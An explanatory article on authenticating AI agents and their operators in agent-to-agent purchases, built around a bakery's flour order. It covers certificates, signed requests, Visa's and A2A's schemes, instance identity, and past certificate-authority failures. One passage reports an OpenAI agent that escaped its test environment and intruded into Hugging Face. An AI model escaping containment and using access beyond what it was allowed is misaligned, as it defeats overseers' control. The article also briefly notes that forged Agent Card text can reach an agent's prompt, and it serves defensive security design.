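# Authenticating AI agents and the parties behind them in agent-to-agent transactions

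## What has to be proved when two agents do business

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as comparing prices or placing an order. If the other party to the order is also an agent, each program must decide from data alone whether the other is what it claims to be. This check is called authentication. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) noted in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that banks and other services already had ways to authenticate their users, while dealings between agents had nothing comparable. The number of proposals has grown since, and most are built from parts that web security already had.

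Suppose Dana, who owns a bakery, tells her agent to buy flour for at most 400 euros within 24 hours. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. A company called Orderly is the operator, which runs the agent and controls its software and keys. Orderly pays for access to the agent's language model, which was trained by another company, the model developer. The agent finds a mill that has its own selling agent, and offers it 390 euros for flour with delivery tomorrow.

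The mill's agent is the relying party here, the one that must decide whether to believe what the other agent presents. Dana's agent has the mirror image of the problem, since somebody may be posing as the mill. The mill's agent might need to know:

- which model produces the other agent's decisions;
- which company operates it;
- which person or organisation it acts for;
- what that principal has allowed it to do, and until when;
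- whether this agent instance, the one running copy now sending messages, is the copy that the principal authorised.

How much each answer matters depends on what the mill is worried about. Dana owes the money, and whether she gave permission affects whether she has to honour the deal. Orderly is the company to call if the agent orders 300 sacks at three in the morning, and the choice of model affects how likely that is. Chan and colleagues expect counterparties to deal more readily with an agent that has a legal entity behind it, because they can pursue that entity if things go wrong. Dana's name need not be public for this, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim.

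One of these answers can easily be right while another is wrong. Orderly may be who it claims to be but have switched last night to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The model and the operator may both be as stated, but a stranger could have opened the Orderly account in the bakery's name, without Dana ever hearing of the order. The agent may really be Dana's but offer 600 euros, which is over the limit, or offer 390 in the twenty-fifth hour, when its authority has expired. The least obvious case concerns the instance of the agent. If Orderly's server crashes and restarts, two copies of the agent may end up carrying out the same instruction. If each buys flour for 390 euros, Dana has spent 780, even though each order is within the limit.

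*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it, and warns that confusing them leads to solutions for the wrong problem. Two companies that run the same model weights share only a model identity, and one configuration may be running as thousands of simultaneous copies. Many organisations do not apply these distinctions in practice. According to figures cited in the paper, 45.6% run their agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If ten copies share one key, a relying party cannot use the key to identify which copy it is dealing with.

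Different parties see different parts of an agent's activity. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company hosting a model sees the calls to the model and the account behind them, but not what the agent then does, while the party receiving the agent's actions sees only those actions. Its example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own evaluation, and the link emerged only when the two investigations met. The traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. In the flour order, the mill sees messages, the model's host sees calls from Orderly's account, and only Orderly sees both. The mill therefore has to take Orderly's word for much of what it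 would like to know, unless other evidence supports it.

Bu (2026) gives a finer list of claims in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*. The list has fourteen provisional classes of claim, and Bu asks protocol designers to state for each one who checks it, how recent the evidence must be and what happens if the check fails. The vocabulary is useful, but the document is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It has no standing as a standard, and the version of 17 August 2026 expires in February 2027. The group for which Bu wrote it has no charter yet, according to the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page.

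| Question | True answer in the flour order | Class in the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model Orderly pays to use | None |
| Operator | Orderly | None of its own; the list of parties has an "agent provider or runtime provider" |
| Principal | Dana | C-002, human or organisational authority |
| Authority | Flour, at most 400 euros, within 24 hours | C-003, delegated scope; C-013, scoped standing grant; C-008, whether it is still current |
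| Instance | The copy working on Dana's instruction | C-001, instance identity |

Dana's instruction looks most like what Bu calls a standing grant. She allowed a kind of purchase in advance but has not approved this particular order from this mill, so an agent that presents her permission as approval of the order overstates what she authorized. Every relevant element of the order must also fall within the grant. If the agent adds a bag of yeast, her permission does not cover the order, however cheap the yeast is.

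The cell for the model is empty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise defines the identity layer as which agent is acting, for which principal and with what authority, and leaves the agent's reliability to a separate document. That separation is defensible in some transactions, since a mill that has been paid may not care which model placed the order, but not when the relying party's risk depends on how the other agent will behave over weeks of dealings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does give model developers a duty to supply verifiable provenance for the model and to signal changes such as fine-tuning so that operators renew their proofs.

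### The cryptography in plain words

Nearly every proposal uses the same few building blocks. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match. If both agents hash the text of the flour order and get the same value, they hold the same text. (They do have to agree on exactly which bytes go in, a detail on which real implementations stumble.)

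A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. It is not feasible to work out the private key from the public one. A signature is a value that the holder computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that somebody holding the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. This check does not establish who that person is, and a signature protects the recipient only if the recipient checks it. Bu reports that a public demonstration of one proposed agent protocol failed 13 of 22 test cases. Its failures included accepting messages with invalid signatures and messages from an unexpected sender. These results apply only to the version of the code that was tested.

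The mill's agent needs a credential, a signed statement about its holder, to link a key to a name. A certificate is a credential that ties a public key to a name such as a domain or a company, and the organisation that signs it, a certificate authority, is supposed to check the applicant first. Dana's permission can also take the form of a delegation credential, signed on her behalf, that records the flour, the 400 euros and the deadline. But the mill's agent must now trust whoever signed the certificate. Another authority may have vouched for that signer, and a third for the second. The chain has to end at a root of trust, a key or organisation that the relying party accepts without further proof. Every scheme has a root of trust, and disagreements between schemes are very often about who it should be.

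None of this shows what code is running on Orderly's computers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an attempt to show that. It is a hardware-isolated area of a chip, designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can hash the code it loads and sign a report of the hash for a remote party. The mill's agent would then have to trust Orderly less and the chip maker more.

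Authentication, which establishes who somebody is, is often confused with authorisation, which settles what they may do. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, adds that when an agent acts for a person, a service has to authenticate both the agent's software and the person, and capture the person's intent to delegate. If Dana gives the agent her password, the mill cannot tell the agent from Dana. South wants to replace such impersonation with delegation, in which the agent remains identifiable as an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between identity binding, which covers who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which covers how much authority is passed on.

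The other distinction is between a bearer token and proof of possession. A bearer token works like a cinema ticket in that anyone holding it, or a copy of it, gets in. With proof of possession, the credential names a public key, and the presenter must also sign something fresh with the matching private key, so a copied credential is useless without that key. According to Bu, a successful check shows that the presenter can use the enrolled key now, but not whether any person approved the request. Likewise, a valid permission does not show that the agent presenting it is the one it was meant for. The mill's agent needs both proof of possession and a valid permission, and both must apply to the same order.

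### Who might lie, and for what

An impostor is a stranger who poses as Orderly's agent to get flour on someone else's account, or as the mill to collect payment for flour that does not exist. This takes no skill if the relying party checks nothing. Browsers and bots identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the User-Agent, but anyone can type anything there, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes that the line carries no cryptographic guarantee. Of the thirty products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could use to check a visitor, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Signatures protect against impostors fairly well, provided the certificate behind them is sound.

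They do much less about a dishonest operator. Orderly holds the real keys, so everything it signs will verify. It could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises and keep the difference, or steer Dana's orders towards mills that pay it a commission. It could also invent customers. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes the general point that authentication by keys doesn't guarantee the operator's real-world identity or the integrity of the agent's code. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity just as well, so there may not be a model at all.

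Dana may also be tempted to cheat. She could gain by denying that she allowed the purchase if the price of flour drops overnight, or by posing as twelve new customers if the mill gives new customers a discount. To counter the denial, the mill needs evidence that she gave permission before the order, which is harder to produce than it seems. Bu points out that a time recorded beside a signature shows at most when somebody signed, and does not by itself establish that the approval came before the purchase took effect.

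Someone who steals a key can do whatever its honest holder could, and every check passes until somebody notices and revokes the credential (withdraws it before it expires). The loss therefore depends on what the thief took. If the thief steals Dana's delegation and its key, 400 euros of flour is at risk for the rest of the day. Orderly's own signing key could expose the trade of all its customers for as long as the certificate lasts.

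### Why a secure channel is not enough

An encrypted connection proves only part of this. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, keeps outsiders from reading or altering messages and uses a certificate to authenticate the machine at the far end. Usually only the server proves its name, though both ends can. If both do, the mill's agent has verified that it has a private connection to one of Orderly's computers, but it has verified nothing about Dana, her 400 euros, the model or the running copy. If a gateway between the companies decrypts the traffic, the private connection ends at the gateway, so the agent has not verified that Orderly's computer is at the other end.

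Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, another one-author Internet-Draft, uses the term "context diversion" for a failure that can occur even when the channel, the permission and the proof of possession all verify. Each is genuine, but they do not belong to the same transaction. Okutomi proposes that the relying party never treat a bare TLS identity as sufficient, and that it accept an agent only if the channel, permission and proof all identify the same intended interaction. The relying party should determine the intended interaction from its own policy, not from what the other side supplies.

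Suppose Orderly also serves the café next door to Dana's bakery and uses one key to sign for all its agents. The café's agent opens an encrypted connection to the mill, proves possession of Orderly's key and presents Dana's permission, which is authentic, unexpired and valid for 400 euros. If the mill's agent checks each of these separately, they all pass, and the mill sends flour to the café and bills Dana for it.

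## How certificates and signed requests identify an agent's operator

Orderly's agent starts the flour deal by connecting to the mill's server. Before it sends an order it has to establish that the server really is mill.example, and it does this the way a web browser does. The server sends a certificate for its name, along with the certificate of the authority that signed it, and the agent's software then runs through a fixed series of checks:

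1. It builds the chain from the mill's certificate up to a root certificate already stored on Orderly's computer.
2. It verifies the signature on each certificate with the public key in the certificate above it.
3. It checks that today's date falls within the validity period of every certificate in the chain.
4. It confirms that each certificate above the mill's carries permission to issue others. Without this check, anyone with a certificate for a bakery's website could issue one for the mill.
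5. It looks for signs that an issuer has revoked any of the certificates, as far as it can find out.
6. It compares the name in the certificate with the name it meant to reach. A flawless chain for some other mill is no use.
7. It demands proof of possession. The server must sign a record of the current connection, which includes random values that both sides have just generated, so a recording of yesterday's connection fails.

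If all seven succeed, the server holds the private key for a certificate that a trusted authority issued for mill.example. How well this identifies the operator depends on what the authority checked before it signed. For most web certificates, it checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It asks the applicant to put a particular file on the website or a particular record in the domain's settings, then checks that it is there. It does not look the applicant up in a company register. Domains also change hands, which is one reason browser makers and authorities agreed to shorten the life of these certificates. Those issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in 2029.

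### Certificates in both directions

The mill still has no evidence about its caller. In mutual TLS, the mill's server requests a certificate too. Orderly's software sends one and signs the record of the connection with its own key. The mill then runs the same checks, but it doesn't know in advance which name to expect, as Orderly's agent did. It can only read the name off the certificate and look for it in its own records. If the name isn't there, the mill knows that the name is authentic but has nothing to connect it to.

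The mill must also decide whose certificates it will accept from callers. The public authorities that serve websites are becoming less useful for this. Let's Encrypt, the largest of them, announced in 2025 that during 2026 it would stop issuing certificates that callers can use to identify themselves. The mill must then rely on private authorities, run by a trade group or by Orderly itself, and install their root certificates beforehand. This is easy to arrange between two companies that trade every day, but much harder for a mill that wants to take orders from agents it has never met.

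### Short-lived names for running programs

Large companies have used mutual TLS between their own programs for years, and these programs start and stop too often for anyone to manage their certificates by hand. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard maintained by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, automates this work. It gives each running program, or workload, a name such as orderly.example/buyer/7f3. A small service on the same machine inspects the program from outside, checking details such as the user account it runs under and the software image it came from. If these match an entry that Orderly's administrators registered, the service issues a certificate that ties the name to a new key. In the reference implementation, the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the service renews it before it expires.

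A relying party finds the keys it needs in a "trust bundle", the set of root keys for everything named under orderly.example. The local service distributes the bundle inside Orderly, but the mill would have to get it from Orderly and keep it up to date. When the program uses its certificate, the TLS handshake prevents replay. SPIFFE also has a token form, which is a bearer token. Anyone who steals a copy can use it, but only with the recipient it names and only for the token's short life.

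The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is closing that gap. Its design uses a certificate or a signed token as the credential, and the workload adds a proof of possession to each request. The proof identifies its recipient, expires quickly and carries a unique number, so the recipient can refuse a second copy. SPIFFE is widely used in production, but WIMSE's documents were still drafts in mid-2026. According to the IETF's notes from the group's July meeting, the draft on credentials had drawn a lot of feedback but needed cleanup rather than a restart, and its editors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco.

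In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026) from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta argue that existing standards are largely sufficient for agents. They propose using WIMSE together with OAuth, the standard by which online services grant software limited access, instead of defining new protocols. This seems right for Orderly's internal systems. It is less useful to the mill, because every name under orderly.example is Orderly's own statement about its own software.

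### Signing the request itself

Another approach is to sign each message rather than authenticate the connection. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 IETF standard, defines how to do this for web requests. The sender chooses parts of the request, writes them out in a fixed order, signs the resulting text and adds the signature to the request. The receiver rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. Because the signature is part of the request, the receiver can still verify it after a gateway has decrypted and forwarded the traffic, provided that the gateway hasn't changed the signed parts.

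The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is adapting this standard to automated visitors, including agents. Its main document is a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose Orderly's agent sends its order for 390 euros of flour at 10:00. Besides the order, the request contains the web address where Orderly publishes its public keys, a short identifier derived from the key in use, the time of signing and an expiry time. The mill's agent then does the following:

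1. It fetches the list of keys from a reserved location on orderly.example, over an ordinary TLS connection, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It picks the key that matches the identifier. If the list doesn't contain that key, the mill must not attribute the request to Orderly.
3. It rebuilds the signed text, verifies the signature and checks that the expiry time has not passed.

If this works, the sender controlled a key that orderly.example publishes as its own. The mill accepts the link between key and name because it fetched the list over TLS, which relies on a certificate authority having checked who controls the domain. In effect, Orderly has used an ordinary website certificate to vouch for software that makes requests, so the mill doesn't need the private roots that mutual TLS would require. In general terms, the mill learns that the sender controls a key that an issuer tied to a name.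 Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The mill should also check which parts of the request Orderly signed. The draft requires a signature to cover the address of the key list and the recipient's host name, here mill.example, but not the body of the request, which contains the price and number of sacks. If Orderly signed only the required parts, anyone who observed the request could reuse the signature on an order for 300 sacks until it expired, possibly 24 hours later under the recommended maximum. To prevent this, Orderly has to sign a hash of the body, and preferably the request's method and path too. Meunier and Major made the hash optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring it would force every agent to hold back data it would otherwise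 stream. Omitting the hash is reasonable for a search crawler, but not for an agent making a purchase.

Even then, someone could send the identical order twice. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the signer uses only once. The mill records the nonces it has received and refuses repeats. Web Bot Auth makes nonces optional, but the mill can reject a request without one and ask for a new signature that includes one.

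The draft also does not provide for revocation. If Orderly loses control of a key, it can remove the key from its list, but a relying party with a stored copy of the list will keep accepting signatures made with that key until the copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

The design drew criticism at the IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define its use cases first, and Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding approach. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address. The September 2026 draft deals with this danger by requiring relying parties to look up the address and the key together. If a mill searched by key alone, it could learn an impostor's key from the impostor's own site. The impostor could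 then sign a request with that key but give Orderly's address, and the mill would attribute the order to Orderly. Orderly could not prevent this, because the mill would never fetch Orderly's list of keys.

The group has adopted the work, which Meunier and Major last revised as an individual draft in August. The September text is the first version under the group's name. It is intended to become a standard and could still change, but companies such as OpenAI already sign requests.

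### Visa's directory of approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature, but Visa takes the domain's role. Developers register their agents with Visa, which publishes the keys in a directory it hosts. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare checks such a request on a shop's behalf. Cloudflare finds the key in Visa's directory, checks the time limits, rejects the request if it has seen the nonce recently, and verifies the signature. The protocol requires a nonce, so its replay protection is stronger than the minimum in Web Bot Auth.

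The signature also includes a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a shop can set different rules for agents' access to its catalogue and its checkout. The sample request in Lohe and Allen's post has the generic Web Bot Auth tag instead, so a request copied from it would fail the check that the post describes. The sample's signature covers the host name and path and is valid for an hour.

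Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* states that validation shows a request to be authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The cryptography supports the claims that the request is authentic and that the parts the agent signed are unaltered. Whether the source is trustworthy depends on Visa's decision to approve the agent, which the mill has to judge separately, as it would any registry's. A small shop may still find the arrangement attractive because it can rely on one company's list instead of assessing thousands of unfamiliar domains.

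According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent can also send data about the customer and the payment, which concern the principal more than the operator. Visa owns the protocol and publishes the specification and sample code for merchants and developers. Mastercard's rival scheme, Agent Pay, also builds on Web Bot Auth, and Mastercard tells merchants to test that they validate its signatures.

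### Signed Agent Cards

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started and the Linux Foundation now oversees, an agent that offers a service identifies itself by publishing an Agent Card. This file lists the agent's name, provider, skills, network address and the credentials that callers need. Dana's agent might find the mill through such a card and send the order to the address listed there, so a forged card can divert the payment. It can also misdirect Dana's agent, because the card's text may end up in the prompt of the agent's model.

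The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a provider to sign an agent's card. The signature covers the whole card except the signature itself and certain fields left at their default values. Since two programs can write out the same card with different spacing or field order, the signer first converts it to a standard form, and the reader does the same before checking the signature. The signature contains a key identifier and may contain a web address for the key. A reader may also use keys it already trusts.

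Whoever signs the card chooses that web address, so a forger can write a card in the mill's name, sign it with a new key and point to a site that serves that key, and the signature will verify. Dana's agent has to establish separately that the key belongs to the mill, for instance by insisting that it come from mill.example. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, that signing establishes the card's integrity but not its signer's identity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification", which is accurate only if the agent reading the card already knows whose key it is.

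The signature format has no nonce or expiry date, so an old card verifies as long as its key remains acceptable, even if the mill has since moved its service to another address. An impostor gains little by copying a current card, because the card still directs customers to the real mill and any change to the address breaks the signature. But Dana's agent still needs the TLS checks, which the specification recommends, to verify the server that delivers the card, because that server need not hold the signing key. AG2's *Card signing*, the instructions for an open-source agent framework, recommends keeping the key, where possible, away from the program that serves the agent.

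Version 1.0 settled the signing procedure in March 2026, and Ghumare reports that the Python and JavaScript toolkits support signing and verification. Signing remains optional, so a missing signature is not evidence of fraud.

### A genuine name for the wrong company

Each mechanism ties a key to a different kind of name, on somebody's authority.

| Evidence | Name it leads to | Who ties the key to the name |
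|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The domain or company in Orderly's certificate | An authority whose root the mill has installed |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE | A workload, such as orderly.example/buyer/7f3 | Orderly |
| Web Bot Auth | The address of Orderly's key list | Whoever controls that address |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent registered with Visa | Visa |
| Signed Agent Card | The provider named in the mill's card | Whoever supplied the key that Dana's agent chose to trust |

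Any of these names may belong to someone other than the company the relying party has in mind. Extended-validation certificates were meant to solve this problem. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that a company legally exists and that the applicant represents it. Browsers used to display the company's name next to the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is a different company, incorporated in Delaware. Carroll reported spending less than an hour of work, $100 on the company and $77 on the certificate. Apple's Safari browser then showed visitors to his site the name "Stripe, Inc" in place of the address.

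The authority had made no mistake. Carroll's company really was called Stripe, Inc, and the certificate gave its state of incorporation. But company names are unique only within a register, and the browser displayed the name without the register. Chrome and Firefox removed the company name from the address bar in 2019. An agent could do better than those browsers by comparing the state and registration number every time, but only if somebody has given it the right values to compare them with.

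The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) offers a more systematic way to identify an operator. It oversees the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators use to tell companies apart. A public database links each code to a name, an address and an entry in a company register. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a credential that ties the code to cryptographic keys. As the root of trust, GLEIF accredits issuers, which check a company and its representatives before issuing a credential. The company can then issue credentials to people who act for it. If Orderly extended that chain to the key its agents sign with, the mill could trace an order to a single registered company.

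The two Stripes would have different codes, so a vLEI distinguishes them. But Carroll's company could legitimately have applied for a code too, so the mill still needs to know which code belongs to the Stripe it wants to deal with. It must either get that code from a source it already trusts, such as a contract, or look it up and read the entry. More than two million companies and other bodies have the ordinary identifier, but only a small fraction hold a vLEI so far, and a bakery is unlikely to have either.

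### One name for thousands of running copies

Even if the mill has the right company, it may not know which of the company's programs it is talking to. A service that uses OAuth, for example, gives each piece of client software an identifier, which goes into the access tokens that the software presents. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, an individual IETF draft, that an agent platform typically registers once and then runs many agents at the same time, one for each user session or task. The services that receive the agents' tokens see only the platform's identifier. In McGuinness's words, "every agent session collapses into one identity", which makes it hard to trace an incident or contain abuse.

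The blog post *Client instances are actors not new clients* gives an example in which one copy of a planning agent steals customer records. The copy has a valid token, its user has delegated the necessary authority, and it proves that it holds the right key. But the identifier in the token identifies only the registered software, not the copy that took the records.

The subject came up at a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the 127th IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion of the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers and concedes that the field has not been very precise about the difference between software and a running instance of it. In Flanagan's example, an agent creates a subagent to do part of its task. Flanagan says that what the service dealing with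 the subagent needs to know depends on the purpose, and that not every party needs every detail.

Suppose that, in the flour order, Orderly's agent starts a subagent to arrange delivery and gives it its own key so that the mill can tell the two apart. The mill then needs some reason to accept that the subagent belongs to the same order. The IETF draft *A2A Trust* (2026) maintains that no current standard defines how a service can verify that an agent legitimately created another, or that the new agent did not gain wider powers in the process. This claim helps justify the standard that the draft itself proposes, but the discussion in San Francisco suggests that others see the same gap.

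McGuinness proposes that an "agent attester" vouch for each instance to the server that issues access tokens. The tokens would then carry an instance identifier and could record the chain from agent to subagent, along with details such as the platform and the model. The OAuth group already has a comparable draft for software such as mobile apps, Looker (2026), *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, in which the company's own server vouches for each installed copy. McGuinness's proposal is at a much earlier stage, and a successor has already replaced McGuinness's more general draft on client instances from earlier in 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*.

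If one copy of Orderly's agent starts ordering flour every ten seconds, instance identifiers would let the mill block that copy and go on serving Orderly's other customers. But if Orderly runs the attester, the mill has only Orderly's word that two identifiers belong to two copies, or that the model named in the token is the one running.

An identifier that follows Dana's agent from shop to shop can also reveal a good deal about Dana. Flanagan worries that services could use such identifiers to link a person's activities across different contexts. Orderly could reduce this risk by giving each task a new identifier, but the mill would then no longer recognise a returning customer by it.

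## What certificate-authority failures show about trusting issuers

Orderly's agent can complete every check on a certificate for mill.example and still pay a stranger, if a certificate authority issued that certificate to the stranger. The checks show that an accepted authority signed the certificate, but the agent can't tell whether the authority should have. Web authorities have made this mistake often and publicly enough to leave a record of how issuers fail and how long the failures take to discover. Agent identity is too new to have a comparable record.

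### Break-ins at an issuer and a reseller

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates in the names of Google, Skype and the CIA, among others. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates. They call the list incomplete because the intruder controlled all eight servers that managed certificates, where DigiNotar also kept most of its logs.

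DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, after someone fixed a broken automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the company's own records. According to the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the company revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 two days later and 75 on 27 July, for a total of 332 of the 531 fraudulent certificates. By the end of the month, DigiNotar believed it had contained the problem. It had not warned the browser makers, and one of the certificates it had missed covered every subdomain of google.com.

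In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google, nearly all of them from Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user wrote in a Google support forum that Chrome would not connect. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. By then the interception had reached 298,140 network addresses, which Hoogstraaten and colleagues consider a very rough guide to the number of people affected. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

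The servers were in a physically well-protected room, but Prins found that a single administrator login with a fairly weak password gave access to all of them, and that the company's public web servers ran outdated software.

Comodo, a much larger authority, had a similar break-in that March but suffered far less damage. The attacker got into a user account at a reseller that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf, and ordered nine certificates for seven domains. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) reports that an internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately. Comodo revoked all nine certificates and suspended the account. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) confirms that the attacker received one certificate but leaves open whether he received the other eight. Comodo blamed a state, on circumstantial evidence such as Iranian network addresses and the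 choice of targets. Fox-IT later found a signature from the Comodo intruder on a DigiNotar server. If the same person was behind both break-ins, the difference in damage is due in large part to Comodo noticing within hours and telling the browser makers.

Comodo also pointed out that a false website certificate is useful only to somebody who can divert the victim's traffic, for instance by controlling how names are looked up. That gives Dana's agent some protection when it contacts the mill, but the mill may not have the same protection against false customers. In mutual TLS the customer's agent opens the connection, so an impostor with a false certificate for orderly.example can connect to the mill and present it without diverting any traffic. Web Bot Auth gives the mill more protection against this attack, because the impostor would also have to divert the mill's request for Orderly's keys.

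### Authority in the wrong hands

Authorities often sign intermediate certificates, which let the holder issue certificates. On 8 August 2011 the Turkish authority TurkTrust issued two of these by mistake to customers who should have received ordinary website certificates. Dark Reading's *Errant Google Domain Traced To CA's Mistakes* traces the error to settings that staff had copied from a test system. TurkTrust passed a KPMG audit that November without anyone discovering the two certificates.

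One of the two intermediate certificates that TurkTrust issued by mistake was installed on a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic. In December 2012 the firewall produced a certificate for google.com, apparently automatically. Chrome detected it on Christmas Eve, more than 16 months after the mistake. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) explains that the company blocked the first intermediate certificate the next day and the other a day later. Google also decided to stop showing extended-validation status for TurkTrust's certificates in Chrome. Mozilla suspended a TurkTrust root, but TurkTrust continued to operate as a certificate authority.

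The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) deliberately gave an intermediate certificate to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. Langley (2015) reports in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that the contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. MCS put the key in a device that intercepts employees' traffic, and the device created certificates for several Google domains. According to SecurityWeek, MCS said CNNIC never told it how to store the key. The intermediate certificate was a test, valid for 23 days, and Google noticed the false certificates about nine days in. Google removed CNNIC's roots from its products, even though neither Google nor CNNIC believed that anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

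An intermediate certificate can list the domains its holder may issue certificates for, and software that checks the chain will reject certificates for any other domain. With such a list, that software would have rejected the certificates MCS issued for Google's domains. CNNIC put the restriction in the contract but not in the certificate, which Mozilla (2015) describes as unconstrained.

### Years of breaking the rules

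Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, admitted in 2015 that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers then found more after a few minutes' work with the public logs of issued certificates. Symantec looked again and found another 164 test certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

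*Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) recounts how Symantec was found in January 2017 to have again issued certificates that the domain owners had not requested. An inquiry that began with 127 certificates grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec replied that Google's claim of 30,000 wrongly issued certificates was exaggerated and misleading, and that Google had singled it out (The Hacker News, 2017). The two companies were partly counting different things. Google's figure covered certificates from partners whose checks Symantec had failed to supervise properly. Most of the names in those certificates may well have been correct, but when the checks are in doubt, a relying party can't tell which names are correct.

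Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust, which Chrome completed in late 2018. Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert by the time Google published the plan, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

Browser makers stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust even though it was not known to have vouched for an impostor. In early 2024, Entrust reported that more than 26,000 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required web link. The omission deceived nobody, but Entrust failed to revoke the certificates within the five days that industry rules allow. Google reviewed this and other incidents from the previous several years, concluded that Entrust had repeatedly failed to keep its commitments, and announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject its new certificates. Mozilla and Apple followed, and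 Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo.

In September 2025 a post on a public mailing list revealed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that many computers use to look up domain names. Fina had issued twelve such certificates since February 2024. It said that staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests and that the keys had never left its control. Among the major browser and operating-system makers, only Microsoft trusted Fina, so Windows was exposed, while Firefox and Apple's devices were not.

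| Case | Certificates | Time until somebody noticed | Who noticed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 531 known | 9 days; 7 weeks for the one used against Google | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user | Removal and bankruptcy |
| Comodo, 2011 | 9 | Hours | Comodo | Reseller's account suspended |
| TurkTrust, 2011–12 | 2 intermediates and 1 for google.com | 16 months | Google, through Chrome | Extended-validation status lost in Chrome |
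| CNNIC, 2015 | 1 intermediate and several for Google domains | About 9 days | Google | Removal by Google; Mozilla refused new certificates |
| Symantec, 2015–17 | About 2,600 tests; later 30,000 in doubt | Years | Google and outside researchers | Gradual removal; business sold |
| Entrust, 2024 | More than 26,000, faulty in form | Months | Readers and writers of public incident reports | New certificates refused; business sold |
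| Fina, 2024–25 | 12 | 18 months | Poster on a public mailing list | Certificates revoked; Microsoft blocked them |

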